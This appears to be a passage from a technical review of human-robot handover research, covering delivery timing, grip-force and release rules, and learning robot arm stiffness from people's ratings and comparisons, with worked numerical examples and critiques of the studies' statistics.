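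The assumption that people consider only the moment of taking is also doubtful. *Choosing Actions* (Rosenbaum, Chapman and colleagues, 2013) describes a waiter who picked up upside-down glasses with his thumb pointing down. This grasp was awkward at first, but it left his thumb pointing up when he turned each glass over and filled it. People in laboratory tests also accepted an awkward first grasp to finish comfortably. A robot that inferred the waiter's preferences only from his posture as he took the glass would wrongly conclude that he liked twisting his forearm. People may plan further ahead in a routine they know well than when a robot hands them something unexpected, so a robot would have to learn how far ahead each person is planning as well as what they find comfortable.

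What people do after a handover can help show whether they took the object the way they preferred or only the way the situation allowed. In *The Grasp Strategy of a Robot Passer Influences Performance and Quality*, Ortenzi, Cini and colleagues (2020) had 22 people take five objects, including a mug and a screwdriver, and use each one as quickly as possible. The robot either held the object in the most stable way, often covering the part that people needed to hold, or left that part free. Leaving it free reduced the time people took to do the task and the number of times they had to adjust their grip, but didn't change how long they took to reach for the object. The grip adjustments therefore showed that people had not been able to take the object as they needed to, which a robot could not have detected by timing only the reach.

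A robot could also present the same object in several ways. If someone always takes a mug by the handle, even when the body is easier to reach, they probably prefer the handle. If they take whichever part is nearest, their choices mostly reflect how the robot held the mug.

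## Timing a delivery around what the receiver is doing

A robot can learn little from how someone takes an object about whether it came at a good moment. A person who is still putting away one plate may not want the next one yet, however comfortably the robot holds it. Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu (2015), in *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, studied how people handle this timing when they pass objects to each other and programmed a robot to do the same. They compared this method with two simpler ones, and participants gave the worst ratings to the method that made the team fastest.

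### How people wait for a busy partner

Eight pairs of people unloaded a dish rack. The giver picked up plates and cups and passed them to the receiver, who put them on a shelf. Each pair did this once with nothing else to do and once with an extra task, in which the receiver had to match the pattern on each item to a particular place on the shelf.

When the receiver had the extra task, givers moved their hands more slowly and often stopped. They paused 79 times in 96 handovers:

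- 35 times with the next item in hand, close to their own body
- 24 times before reaching for the next item
- 17 times after reaching towards the item but before picking it up
- 3 times with the item held out to the receiver

Givers usually slowed down first and stopped only if they had to. They almost never kept a plate held out in front of someone who was busy. This fits Strabala and colleagues' suggestion that people carry objects close to themselves to show "not yet".

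### Recognising that someone is busy

A depth camera followed the receiver's joints, and the software calculated three things from them:

- the speed and direction of the hand in use
- how far the arm extends, as the hand's position relative to the middle of the spine
- how closely the hand approaches the midpoint between giver and receiver, which is roughly where handovers happen

The researchers labelled the dish-rack recordings with six receiver states: taking the object, handover, bringing the object to the body, placing it, drawing back the hand, and idle. To classify a new moment, the software finds the 35 labelled moments most like it and chooses the most common state among them. If 30 of the 35 are labelled "placing", it predicts placing with 86% confidence.

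The software was right 85.4% of the time on pairs whose recordings it had not used, compared with 46.9% for always guessing the most common state. Ignoring low-confidence predictions raised the accuracy to 91.7% but left about 17% of moments without a prediction. Most of these gaps occurred as the person changed from one state to another. In the later test with a robot, the gaps lasted only 0.2 seconds on average.

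The states describe what the person's hands are doing, so the classifier can't detect that someone holding a plate is working out where to put it. The robot uses time instead. Receivers without the extra task took 1.36 seconds on average to bring an item in and place it, and the robot treats anyone who takes longer as busy. It then slows down, and stops when it reaches its waiting position. It picks this position at random, weighted by how often human givers had paused at each point. When the person moves on, the robot returns to its normal speed.

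The threshold is the same for everyone, so the robot will also slow down for someone who puts plates away slowly but has nothing else to do.

### Three ways to time the next plate

Huang and colleagues compared three methods with 24 people, whose average age was 20.5 and who had little experience with robots:

- The proactive robot fetched the next item at once and held it out, whether or not the person was ready.
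- The reactive robot started fetching only when the person had finished and was idle.
- The adaptive robot slowed down or waited when the person was busy.

Each person used every method at two levels of task demand. At the low level, they only had to put four plates and two cups on a shelf. At the high level, each item also had an arithmetic problem, such as 7 × 2 − 2 + 6 ÷ 3 − 9 + 2 × 8 ÷ 4, and the answer (here 9) determined where the item went.

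At low demand, the methods did not differ significantly in performance or ratings, because people put items away faster than the robot could bring them. The choice of method mattered when the sums made people slower than the robot.

| At high demand | Proactive | Adaptive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time, idle time and overlapping activity | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Ratings of fluency, intelligence, awareness and patience | Worst | Better | Better |

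The ratings of the adaptive and reactive robots did not differ significantly. One participant described "feeling like I have to pick up the next plate" while still holding a plate and working on the sum. Another found the reactive robot "almost too slow", because they would finish a sum and then have to wait.

The proactive robot did best on the usual measures of fluency, but people found working with it less fluent. As expected, they also rated a robot that waits for them as more patient.

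The paper doesn't report how many sums people got right. If someone guessed an answer so they could deal with the waiting plate, the team would have looked more efficient.

### What a reward for low idle time leaves out

A robot that learned its timing from a reward for speed or low idle time could easily end up behaving like the proactive robot. De Lazzari, Terreran and colleagues (2025), in *PACE*, trained a robot to minimise this cost while it helped people assemble a chair:

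cost = robot idle time + 3 × human idle time

The same formula applies to an invented dish-rack example. Suppose someone needs 12 seconds to solve a sum and put a plate away. The robot needs 6 seconds to fetch the next plate and bring it close to its body, then 2 seconds to hold it out. The transfer itself takes no time.

| Timing | Time per plate | Human idle | Robot idle | Plate held out too early | Cost |
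|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 12 s | 0 s | 4 s | 4 s | 4 |
| Adaptive | 14 s | 2 s | 6 s | 0 s | 12 |
| Reactive | 20 s | 8 s | 12 s | 0 s | 36 |
| Perfect prediction | 12 s | 0 s | 4 s | 0 s | 4 |

A robot that could predict exactly when the person will finish would keep the plate close to its body and hold it out just in time. The person would be much happier with this than with the proactive robot, but the formula gives both robots the same value because it leaves out the 4 seconds that the proactive robot holds the plate in front of someone who is still doing a sum.

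If the robot can't predict that well, it has to choose between the proactive and adaptive methods, and the proactive one ranks higher under the formula. A penalty of more than 2 points for each second that the robot holds the plate out too early would reverse that ranking. The right penalty depends on how much people mind early offers, so designers would have to learn it from them.

The weight of 3 also favours early arrival. When the finishing time is uncertain, each second of earliness adds 1 point to the penalty and each second of lateness adds 3. The average penalty is lowest if the robot aims for the moment when there is a 25% chance that the person has already finished, so it will be early for three deliveries out of four. If the time for a step is normally distributed with a mean of 40 seconds and a standard deviation of 8 seconds, the robot should arrive after 34.6 seconds. De Lazzari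 and colleagues chose the weight because running a robot costs roughly a third as much as human labour. The weight therefore reflects the price of people's time, which may have little to do with how they feel about early offers.

Even so, their robot worked well with people. Twelve participants, two of whom had also supplied training data, assembled the chair with the robot, which helped them carry a side of the chair and handed them two Allen keys. Software estimated how much of the current step each participant had completed by comparing their right-hand movements with earlier recordings. The researchers also tested a version without this estimate and one that helped only when people pressed a button.

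| Method | Human idle | Robot idle | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 37.4 s | 0 s | 112.3 |
| Learned timing, no progress estimate | 3.9 s | 16.7 s | 28.3 |
| Learned timing with progress estimate | 4.3 s | 5.9 s | 18.8 |

Five of the 12 participants wrote that they preferred the robot to track their progress, and many liked that it helped only when they had nearly finished a step. The questionnaire results are harder to interpret, because the paper reports that the version without the progress estimate got the best ratings for fluency and satisfaction but uses these ratings to support the full version. It may have named the wrong version.

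A reward for low idle time did less harm here than the dish-rack results would suggest, possibly because this robot had other work. It sorted cubes between deliveries, so arriving too early took up time it could have spent sorting. The dish-rack robot had nothing else to do, so it lost nothing by holding out a plate too soon.

### When measured and felt fluency disagree

Other studies have also found gaps between measured fluency and what people feel. Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023), in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, had 30 people adjust a robot's speed, position and release force by repeatedly choosing between two handovers. Afterwards, the delays between one partner's action and the other's were shorter. But neither the change in a person's delays (r = −0.09) nor the change in their idle time (r = 0.10) correlated much with how fluent they found the handovers.

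Gupte and colleagues counted an increase in human idle time as an improvement in fluency, while Huang and colleagues counted it as a decline. *MAD-TN* (2019) describes a study by Guy Hoffman in which people watched a simulated person and robot take turns. Viewers' sense of fluency was related to the person's idle time, but not significantly to the robot's idle time or to how much the two worked at once. A robot rewarded for reducing its own idle time may therefore improve that measure without seeming more fluent to people.

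People can also prefer help that slows them down. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) had 18 people build a coloured tower from memory, with some of the bricks out of reach. They finished fastest alone, but 67% preferred a robot that brought bricks without being asked, and 28% preferred one that brought them on request. Only one person preferred to work alone. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so its timing was probably better than current software could achieve.

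Proactive help also did well in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* by Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016), in which 18 people prepared trays with a robot. The proactive robot scored best on measured fluency, and people liked it most. They preferred asking for help to having a robot step in only when it detected a problem, even though asking led to more waiting and slower work.

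These results seem to contradict those from the dish rack, but the robots delivered objects differently. The tray robot put objects in place itself and the brick robot dropped bricks off near the person, so nobody had to take an object from a gripper at a particular moment. The proactive robot at the dish rack held out each plate until the person took it. People may not mind early deliveries as long as they can leave the object until they want it. Researchers could test this with a robot that puts an item down within reach whenever the person is busy.

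Experience with robots may also affect how people respond to a robot's timing. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), groups of people solved puzzles with a robot's help. Participants who had used robots before rated the reactive robot as more intelligent than the proactive one, while participants without that experience felt less discomfort with the proactive one.

### Timing when the robot is the receiver

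Robots that receive objects have a similar problem, since they must decide when to reach out. Leusmann, Felder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, asked people directly about the timing. Twenty people aged 18 to 37, nearly all students, handed a one-litre bottle to a robot arm, starting when a chime sounded. The robot detected the coming handover from their movements, and the researchers varied how soon it responded.

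The researchers tested five settings, with average delays of 2.4 to 6.0 seconds between the chime and the robot's first movement. Each person tried every setting twice, with four handovers each time, for a total of 800 handovers and 200 sets of ratings. Participants rated the timing on a scale from too early to too late. The researchers fitted a straight line to these ratings and report the point where it crossed "right time", 3.38 seconds, as the preferred reaction time.

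That line explains only 28% of the variation in the ratings. A rough calculation from the five average delays suggests that the typical scatter around it is as large as the effect of moving the robot's start by two seconds. Some of this scatter must come from differences between people, and some from people giving inconsistent answers. The paper doesn't give each person's preferred time, so we can't tell how much comes from each. The ratings for the 3.3-second setting also did not differ significantly from those for the 2.4-second and 4.2-second settings. The results therefore don't show that 3.38 seconds is a precise preference that most people share.

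The number also depends on this setup. The delay includes the time people took to pick up the bottle after the chime. The robot then needed another 4.6 seconds to reach the transfer point, so people may have wanted it to start early because it was slow. Leusmann and colleagues contrast their result with the 429 to 626 milliseconds that Controzzi and colleagues found when people received objects from a robot. The roles, robots and setups all differed, so the gap doesn't show that people are more patient as givers.

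Changing the delay also had no significant effect on how fluent people found the handovers, even though they could tell that the robot was late.

To reach out early, the robot must also predict where the object will be. Nemlekar, Dutia and Li (2019), in *Object Transfer Point Estimation for Fluent Human-Robot Handovers*, combined two predictions. The first is available before the person moves and depends on where they stand, their height and how far they can reach. The second comes from the movement of their arm, but it becomes reliable only after about 45% of the movement. The robot takes a weighted average:

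predicted point = (1 − w) × first prediction + w × second prediction, where w = 1 − (1 − share of movement completed)³

Suppose the first prediction is 60 cm from the giver and the second is 40 cm. After 10% of the movement, w is 0.27 and the robot aims for 54.6 cm. Halfway through, w is 0.88 and it aims for 42.5 cm.

This made predictions at the start of the movement 32.5% more accurate than predictions from the arm's movement alone. The time until the robot's hand arrived fell from 3.84 to 3.11 seconds. The robot's planning and arm movement took 2.82 of those 3.11 seconds, so better prediction could hardly shorten the time further. In a separate test with two people, the receiver's hand arrived after 1.21 seconds.

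Nemlekar and colleagues measured accuracy and speed but did not ask anyone how they liked the handovers. Their first prediction partly relies on a study in which 20 people handed a bottle to a robot. On average, people extended their arms almost fully, but the robot stood more than a metre away, so they may have had little choice. A robot that reaches for the same point might make people stretch.

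### Copying a human operator's timing

A robot can also learn timing from a person who is good at it. In *Crafting with a Robot Assistant* (2023), a hidden operator controlled a robot that brought tools and materials to people building and painting a birdhouse. The robot needed 9 seconds to drive from the storage desk to the person. If the operator expected the person to finish in less than 9 seconds, the operator sent the robot before the person had signalled. The operator also sent it early if the person needed an item immediately, even if the person was still working.

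*Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* describes a policy that learned from 565 handover episodes in which an operator controlled the robot. The policy used the position of the person's upper body to predict when the operator would send the robot, stretch out its arm and pull the arm back. Its predictions were 98% to 99% accurate in tests on recordings. But when 20 new people worked with the robot, an observer rated 37% of the handover episodes as bad and 46% as good.

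The frequency of the readings helps explain this gap. The recordings contained ten a second, so an error rate of 2% would produce about 12 wrong decisions a minute, and a single one could send the robot over at a bad time. The policy also had no information about how far the task had progressed, and it sometimes misclassified painting or assembly movements as a sign that the person was ready. The observer noted timing errors of this kind with 12 of the 20 people during assembly and 15 during painting. Six people said that they felt rushed or that the robot seemed impatient at times.

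Participants also rated the robot lower than an earlier group had rated the operator-controlled one. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 3.53 versus 3.89 for fluency and 3.54 versus 4.10 for trust. The paper reports both differences as significant, but it used a test for paired ratings on two groups of different people, so the p-values are unreliable.

The learned policy took less time per handover episode than the operator, so here too, faster handovers did not feel more fluent. The operator kept the robot at the storage desk for longer, and beside the person for less time, than the policy did. The human givers at the dish rack had done much the same when they kept the next plate close to themselves.

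The operator also adapted more to each person as the hour went on, and pause length varied most between people during painting. People's ratings of the operator-controlled robot rose significantly from the first stage to the last, while their ratings of the autonomous robot did not. The autonomous robot's policy was trained on all the operator's sessions together and did not adjust to individuals.

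### Being ready and wanting the object

All these robots predict something researchers can check on a recording, such as whether someone has put down a plate or where they held out a bottle. But the recording doesn't show when the person would have liked the robot to act. One person may be ready for the next plate but want a moment's rest, while another may want the next brush beside them long before they finish with the first.

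Even a perfect prediction of the operator's decisions would have reproduced only the operator's judgement of what people wanted. Asking people whether a delivery came too early or too late, as Leusmann and colleagues did, gives more direct evidence. A robot could combine their answers with a prediction of when the person will be ready:

delivery time = predicted finishing time + personal adjustment

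If the robot predicts that someone will finish in 40 seconds and has learned that they like the next item 5 seconds before they finish, it should deliver the item after 35 seconds. For someone who likes a 5-second break first, it should deliver after 45 seconds. The robot needs to know both the expected finish time and the person's preferred timing, because someone who says "too early" may dislike early deliveries in general, or the robot may have misjudged when they would finish. It can tell which by recording when the person finished.

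One adjustment per person may not be enough, since operators' timing varied more from person to person during painting than during assembly. Some people would also rather choose the timing themselves each time. In the study by Arreghini and colleagues, those who preferred to request bricks said they wanted more control, which even a robot that predicted their requests perfectly would take away.

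## How firmly to hold and when to let go

Once the receiver is ready and has a hand on the object, the robot has to decide when to let go. Raising the release threshold makes drops rarer but tugs more common.

No single pull force for triggering release suits everyone. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) watched 68 people who had never physically interacted with the robot take objects from it. The robot let go at a pull of 3 N. Some people pulled straight away and had the object within three seconds. Others held it gently, noticed that the robot hadn't let go, and pulled harder. Still others never pulled hard enough, and some of them told the robot to let go. This last group got the object only because the gripper opened automatically ten seconds after the robot asked them to take it.

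A lower threshold would help people who barely pull, but the robot would then also let go when someone knocks the object. *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026) describes a robot that uses the recent history of its touch readings as well as their current strength. In the hardest test, people gave a package short pulls that could be as strong as a real attempt to take it. The robot held on through these and let go when a pull lasted. It succeeded in 93% of trials, or 92% when the timing of the release also counted. On that stricter measure, a version without the touch history succeeded in 45% of trials, and a version whose arms did not yield to the person succeeded in 80%. With the unyielding arms, people sometimes pulled the package out before the robot's hands had finished opening.

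Methods like this help a robot recognise that someone is taking the object, but they don't determine how firmly the robot should hold it until then. Many researchers have copied human givers to decide how firmly to hold.

### How people let go

Chan (2012), in *A human-inspired controller for robot-human object handovers*, began by measuring the forces in handovers between people. Eighteen participants in pairs passed each other a baton that weighed 483 to 678 g, depending on the trial. Sensors in the baton recorded grip force and load force.

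Giver and receiver adjusted their grip to the load in much the same way. As the receiver took over the weight, the giver's grip force decreased almost linearly with the load the giver still carried. This relation did not hold when either person was carrying very little. Givers kept squeezing slightly even after the receiver supported the whole baton, so the receiver had to pull a little to get it. This pull averaged 2.36% of the baton's weight, or about 0.11 to 0.16 N. Chan concluded that the giver is responsible for the object's safety, while the receiver controls the pace of the handover.

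Medina and colleagues again found a nearly linear relation between grip and load in 25 handovers among three people, who held the object with the whole hand instead of the fingertips. Load and how hard the two people pushed or pulled along the direction of the handover were both strong predictors of the giver's grip.

*A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (Khanna, Björkman and Smith, 2023) contains the largest set of measurements, from 8,672 handovers by 13 pairs. In 12 of the 13 pairs, givers took significantly longer to release the baton when it weighed 1.8 kg than when it weighed 0.8 kg. In nine pairs, givers took longer with their eyes closed. In ordinary handovers, the average release time ranged from 389 milliseconds in the fastest pair to 560 in the slowest.

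They also found that the receiver's grip became stronger than the giver's before most of the load had shifted. If a robot waits for the load to shift, the receiver therefore probably has a good hold, but the robot will start to let go later than a person would. According to *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads*, human givers start the release based on a prediction of what the receiver will do, then use feedback to control the rest.

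### A rule for the robot's grip

Chan's measurements lead to a simple rule for the robot:

grip force = slope × load force + safety margin

The slope is how much the robot squeezes for each newton it carries, and the margin is the grip force that remains when it carries nothing. Suppose the robot hands over the 15 N bottle from the earlier example, with a friction coefficient of 0.5. It uses a slope of 2 and a margin of 3 N, and the person takes over the weight in 400 milliseconds. These numbers are invented, but the duration is typical of people.

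| Time since contact | Robot's load force | Least grip to prevent slipping | Grip under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 15 N | 30 N | 33 N |
| 100 ms | 12 N | 24 N | 27 N |
| 200 ms | 7.5 N | 15 N | 18 N |
| 300 ms | 3 N | 6 N | 9 N |
| 400 ms | 0 N | 0 N | 3 N |
| Slight upward pull | Below 0 N | 0 N | Fingers open |

A robot that opened its fingers when the person held half the weight would keep squeezing with 33 N for 200 milliseconds. The person's load would then jump from 7.5 to 15 N. Under the linear rule, the person takes the weight gradually and can change the pace at any time.

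The rule also works in reverse. If the person's hand slips while the robot is carrying 3 N, the load on the robot rises and the robot tightens its grip. It has to tighten quickly, because its 9 N grip can support only 4.5 N.

The larger the margin, the harder the person may have to tug at the end. Friction can resist an upward pull of up to 1.5 N with a margin of 3 N, and up to 5 N with a margin of 10 N. Chan's robot avoided most of this resistance by opening its fingers once it sensed a slight upward pull.

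The right slope depends on the object's surface. If the bottle is wet and the friction coefficient is only 0.4, the robot needs 37.5 N to hold it. The rule gives 33 N, so the bottle would slip before anyone touched it.

In *A human-inspired object handover controller*, Chan, Parker and colleagues (2013) programmed the rule into a PR2, a two-armed research robot. They compared four variations of the controller in a user study and found that their design produced human-like handovers that people preferred. Chan's thesis also reports that these handovers were more efficient and intuitive than those of existing controllers.

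This is direct evidence that people like a grip that follows the load, but weaker evidence that they want the particular slope and margin human givers use, because comparing four settings can only identify the best of the four. To show that the human values are best, researchers would have to test values above and below them and find that people like both less.

The exact grip force may not matter much for a handover to work. In *Implementation of a robot-human object handover controller on a compliant underactuated hand*, Chan, Kumagai and colleagues (2014) applied the rule to a robot with flexible hands that could not control grip force accurately. They estimated the forces from the difference between where the joints should have been and where they were. The handovers were still safe and smooth.

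### When the robot takes the object

When the robot is the receiver, the person decides when to let go, and researchers can measure how hard the robot has to pull first. Pan, Croft and Niemeyer, in *Exploration of Geometry and Forces Occurring within Human-to-Robot Handovers*, did this at Disney Research, the entertainment company's research arm. Twenty-two people recruited within the company each handed a 250 g baton to a robot arm 24 times. The robot held the baton with an electromagnet, and the researchers varied three things:

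- The arm started either raised, near the place of the handover, or lowered.
- The magnet either switched on 1 cm from the baton and snapped it up, or switched on only after the robot had pressed gently against the baton.
- The robot pulled away at either 10 or 20 cm per second.

The arm's starting position had no significant effect on the forces, but it did affect how people presented the baton. When the arm started raised, they held the baton closer to horizontal and varied less in how far to the side they held it.

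The speed of the pull mattered most. Doubling it nearly doubled the peak force, and several participants said the fast robot seemed to yank the baton out of their hand. People need about 150 milliseconds to react to a touch. At the slow speed, the force peaked after 147 milliseconds, by which time the robot could have moved about 1.5 cm. At the fast speed, it peaked much sooner, before people could respond. The peak force in a fast handover is therefore a poor guide to when the giver wanted to let go.

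The gentle contact roughly halved the peak pull, but people found both it and the fast pull more uncomfortable than the snapping magnet with a slow pull. The gentle contact may have been less comfortable because the robot pressed against people and took longer to make contact. A robot that learned to minimise pulling force would still have chosen the gentle contact.

Across all conditions, the peak force averaged 5.48 N, or 223% of the baton's weight. Pan and colleagues call this a nearly 100-fold increase over the 2.36% that Chan measured between people. In newtons, the increase is only about 35- to 50-fold, because Pan's baton was lighter than Chan's. Chan's participants also passed the baton vertically, so his figure is the pull beyond its weight, whereas the robot pulled roughly horizontally.

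The forces fell steadily over the 24 trials, and participants reported less discomfort and more warmth towards the robot. The researchers varied the order of the conditions between participants, so the order is unlikely to explain the trend. People may have come to trust the robot and let go sooner. They may also just have learned to predict its movements and relaxed their arms, without changing when they let go. The researchers did not measure trust directly, so they could not separate these explanations. In either case, if a robot set its forces from someone's first few handovers, those values would soon be out of date.

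People also disagree about how much of the work a robot should do. In *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers*, Faris, Tadeja and Forni (2025) had 16 people hand a cardboard box to two versions of a robot. The "authoritative" version followed the box and took it while the person waited. The "cooperative" version was slower, and the person had to bring the box to it.

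Software moved the robot as if springs connected its gripper to the box. Each spring pulled with this force:

pull = maximum × tanh(stiffness × distance ÷ maximum)

The tanh function makes each spring's pull grow with distance at first and then level off at a maximum. The authoritative robot combined a weak spring that worked over long distances with a stiff one that had a low maximum and mattered at close range. The researchers made the robot cooperative by switching off the stiff spring, which left it little force to close the final gap. For example, if the weak spring has a stiffness of 20 N per metre and a maximum of 20 N, and the stiff one has a stiffness of 200 N per metre and a maximum of 5 N, together they pull with 10.8 N at 30 cm and 2.1 N at 1 cm. The weak spring alone pulls with 5.8 N at 30 cm and 0.2 N at 1 cm.

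Each person tried both robots with and without a headset display that showed where the robot planned to grasp the box. Twelve people preferred the authoritative robot and four preferred the cooperative one. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Those who chose the authoritative robot liked that it was responsive and did most of the work, while those who chose the cooperative robot liked being involved and making up for its inaccuracies. Questionnaires on workload, anxiety, flow and usability showed no significant differences.

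Faris and colleagues varied how the robot approached, so their results aren't direct evidence about grip. The cooperative robot was also slower, and some people weren't sure when to give it the box. Participants may have disliked the waiting or the confusion more than sharing the work. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about making robots copy people. People usually meet each other about halfway, but most of these participants were happy to let the robot come to them.

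### What copying people assumes

Designers who copy human forces don't have to learn preferences by collecting ratings or comparisons or by modeling comfort, but they have to assume that people want a robot to use the same forces that people use with each other.

In *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers*, Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2023) relied on recorded human handovers instead of asking people what they wanted. They trained a neural network on 1,235 handovers to predict how the giver's grip force would fall over the next 0.58 seconds. In a test on 253 handovers by two other pairs, its predictions were close to the real grip forces. They propose using these predictions to control a robot's grip. The network's score depends only on how well it matches human givers, so it would be the same whether or not receivers liked those givers' timing.

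The best evidence for the assumption, besides Chan's user study, is a test the same team describes in *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers*. They trained a network to recognise when a human giver would start to let go, using the last 0.83 seconds of force readings. Twenty people then took objects from a robot that used this network, a load-based rule or a pull threshold. Nineteen of them ranked the network's handovers most natural, and people also preferred them overall.

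However, the network also detected handovers faster than the other methods, at least with the object used in training, so people may have liked the speed more than the resemblance to a human. In another experiment, eleven people took an object from a robotic hand that used several human-like release patterns, and they found the handovers more fluent when the hand reacted and opened faster. If people prefer some human-like releases to others, being human-like isn't enough, and they might like a robot that lets go faster than any person would.

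Human timing also reflects human limits. Givers let go more slowly when their eyes are closed, presumably because they are less sure of the receiver's hold. A robot that copied human timing would copy this delay even if it had better information, such as from the small test movements that Li and colleagues use to check the receiver's grasp. Givers also keep a slight grip at the end, which protects the object when they are unsure of the receiver's hold. A robot that is sure has less reason to make people pull against it.

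The assumption also requires people to treat a robot as they would another person, and often they don't. Of the 68 people who took objects from the robot with the 3 N threshold, 48 changed how they did so over repeated handovers, and 27 of those changed a lot, switching between pulling and just holding on. The robot's planned failures and requests for help during the task may have made people more cautious than usual. But the falling forces in the Disney experiment also suggest that people change how they take objects from a robot, and that robot had no planned failures.

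People can hide a badly chosen release by adapting to it. They can grab a bottle when they see that the robot is about to drop it, or pull harder when they feel resistance. Li and colleagues blindfolded their participants so that they would compensate less for the robot's mistakes. When the receiver is sighted and practised, a smooth handover may be due as much to the receiver as to the robot's settings.

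Even if people wanted robots to use the same forces as humans, designers would have to choose which humans to copy. In the 13-pair recordings, the slowest pair took 44% longer to let go than the fastest, and an average of the two might suit neither. Human recordings can still give a robot a safe starting point, which it can adjust using each person's feedback once that person has had some practice.

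## Learning arm stiffness and release force from ratings and comparisons

Kupcsik and colleagues chose their robot's initial settings by hand, then adjusted them using people's feedback. The robot held out a 1.5-litre bottle of water, and a person walked up and took it. The person then rated the handover from 1 to 10 or said whether it was better than the previous one. The settings could vary with the speed of the person's hand, because the researchers wanted the robot to also serve moving receivers, such as marathon runners passing a water station.

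The robot adjusted seven numbers:

- three stiffness values for moving the bottle, one vertical and two horizontal
- one stiffness value for turning the bottle
- how much the fingers move as the load on the robot changes
- how close the person's hand must be before the robot moves the bottle towards it
- how close the hand must be before the robot stops using its camera and predicts the rest of the hand's path

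The fifth setting replaces the slope in the linear grip-force rule because this robot could control its fingers' position but not their force.

### From answers to a reward

Kupcsik and colleagues estimated a latent reward for every combination of settings and hand speed. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar combinations have similar rewards, so it can also estimate rewards for combinations the robot has never tried.

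Suppose the model starts by predicting a reward of 6 for everything, with a standard deviation of 2, and ratings scatter around the true reward with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then rates a handover 8.5. The estimate for those settings rises to 8 rather than 8.5, because part of the rating may be noise. The estimate rises to 7 for settings whose rewards have a correlation of 0.5 with these, and stays at 6 for uncorrelated settings.

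Comparisons need a different formula, since "better than the last one" isn't a number:

probability of preferring A to B = Φ((reward of A − reward of B) ÷ (√2 × noise))

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The noise is the standard deviation of a person's error in judging one handover. A comparison involves two such errors, so the formula multiplies the noise by √2.

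| Reward gap | Chance of preferring the better handover, noise 1 | Chance of preferring the better handover, noise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 57% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |

The exponential rule that Bestick and colleagues used for grasps gives 73% for a gap of 1, so the two rules make similar predictions.

The software looks for rewards that come close to the ratings, make the observed comparisons likely and change smoothly from one combination to the next. As with the exponential rule, only the differences between rewards affect comparisons, so the robot needs the ratings to set the overall level. People mostly gave ratings when a handover was very good or very bad, for instance when it felt close to a human one or the robot didn't let go. The comparisons helped rank the handovers in between.

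### Changing the settings in limited steps

The robot draws the value of each setting at random around an average, so that it keeps trying new values. At the start, the vertical stiffness averaged 450 N per metre with a standard deviation of 75, so about two-thirds of the handovers used a value between 375 and 525.

To improve the averages, the software simulates many more draws and uses the Gaussian process to predict how people would have scored them. This spares people a great many real handovers. Each draw then receives a weight:

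weight = e^((predicted reward − baseline) ÷ temperature)

The baseline depends on hand speed, so the software compares each draw with what is normal at that speed. With a temperature of 1, a draw with a predicted reward of 8 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a reward of 7. The software fits new averages and a new spread to the weighted draws, and the robot uses them for its next real handovers.

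A very low temperature would send the robot straight to the settings with the highest predicted reward, but people may have barely tested those settings and the model may overestimate their reward. Kupcsik and colleagues therefore limited how far each update could move from the previous distribution. They measured this distance as relative entropy, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more, and capped it at 0.75. If only the average vertical stiffness changed, it could move by up to about 92 N per metre in one update. When several settings change at once, the cap applies to their combined change, so each can move less.

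The robot did 40 handovers before the first update and 10 more before each later one. The researchers ran the procedure five times from the beginning. The estimated reward, averaged over the five runs, rose from 6.8 to about 8.

### Slow hands and fast hands

The learned average for each setting is a linear function of hand speed, with a value for a hand at rest and a fixed change for each additional metre per second.

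| Setting | Starting value | Learned, hand at rest | Learned, hand at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical stiffness | 450 N/m | 474 N/m | 193 N/m |
| Horizontal stiffness, in the direction people came from | 275 N/m | about 180 N/m | about 235 N/m |
| Horizontal stiffness, other direction | 275 N/m | about 180 N/m | about 170 N/m |
| Rotational stiffness | 2.75 Nm/rad | 1.29 Nm/rad | 0.98 Nm/rad |
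| Finger setting | 2.5 | 3.63 | 4.23 |
| Robot starts following the hand at | 60 cm | 54 cm | 55 cm |
| Robot stops using the camera at | 20 cm | 27 cm | 32 cm |

The lower rotational stiffness let people turn the bottle easily as they took it. The large drop in vertical stiffness at higher speeds reduced the force on the person's hand.

People's hands moved at between 0.1 and 1 metre per second in the experiments, so the values for a hand at rest are extrapolated. The learned vertical stiffness is higher than the starting value only below about 0.09 metres per second, although Kupcsik and colleagues describe it simply as slightly higher. At 0.1 metres per second, the line gives 446 N per metre, almost exactly the starting value, and the robot learned to use lower stiffness for faster hands.

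Extending the line to higher speeds is riskier. Vertical stiffness falls by 281 N/m for each additional 1 m/s, so it would reach zero at about 1.7 m/s, not much faster than an ordinary walk. For a runner's hand moving at 3 m/s, the formula gives a negative stiffness, which would make the arm push the bottle further off course. A robot at a marathon would need feedback from people moving at that speed, and its formula would need a curve or a minimum value instead of the straight line.

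The finger setting became more cautious. At its starting value, the fingers stayed still until the person carried half the bottle's weight. At the learned value for a hand at rest, the person had to carry at least 0.8 of it. Kupcsik and colleagues report that at a setting of 5, the person has to support 1.2 times the weight. A straight line between their figures gives about 0.98 of the weight at the setting for a hand moving at 1 metre per second.

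By the researchers' figures, the bottle weighed about 20 N. Dividing the force needed to move the fingers by the vertical stiffness gives a rough idea of how far the person has to lift the bottle first:

| | Starting settings | Learned, hand at rest | Learned, hand at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force before the fingers move | 10 N | 16 N | 19.6 N |
| Vertical stiffness | 450 N/m | 474 N/m | 193 N/m |
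| Lift needed | 2.2 cm | 3.4 cm | 10.2 cm |

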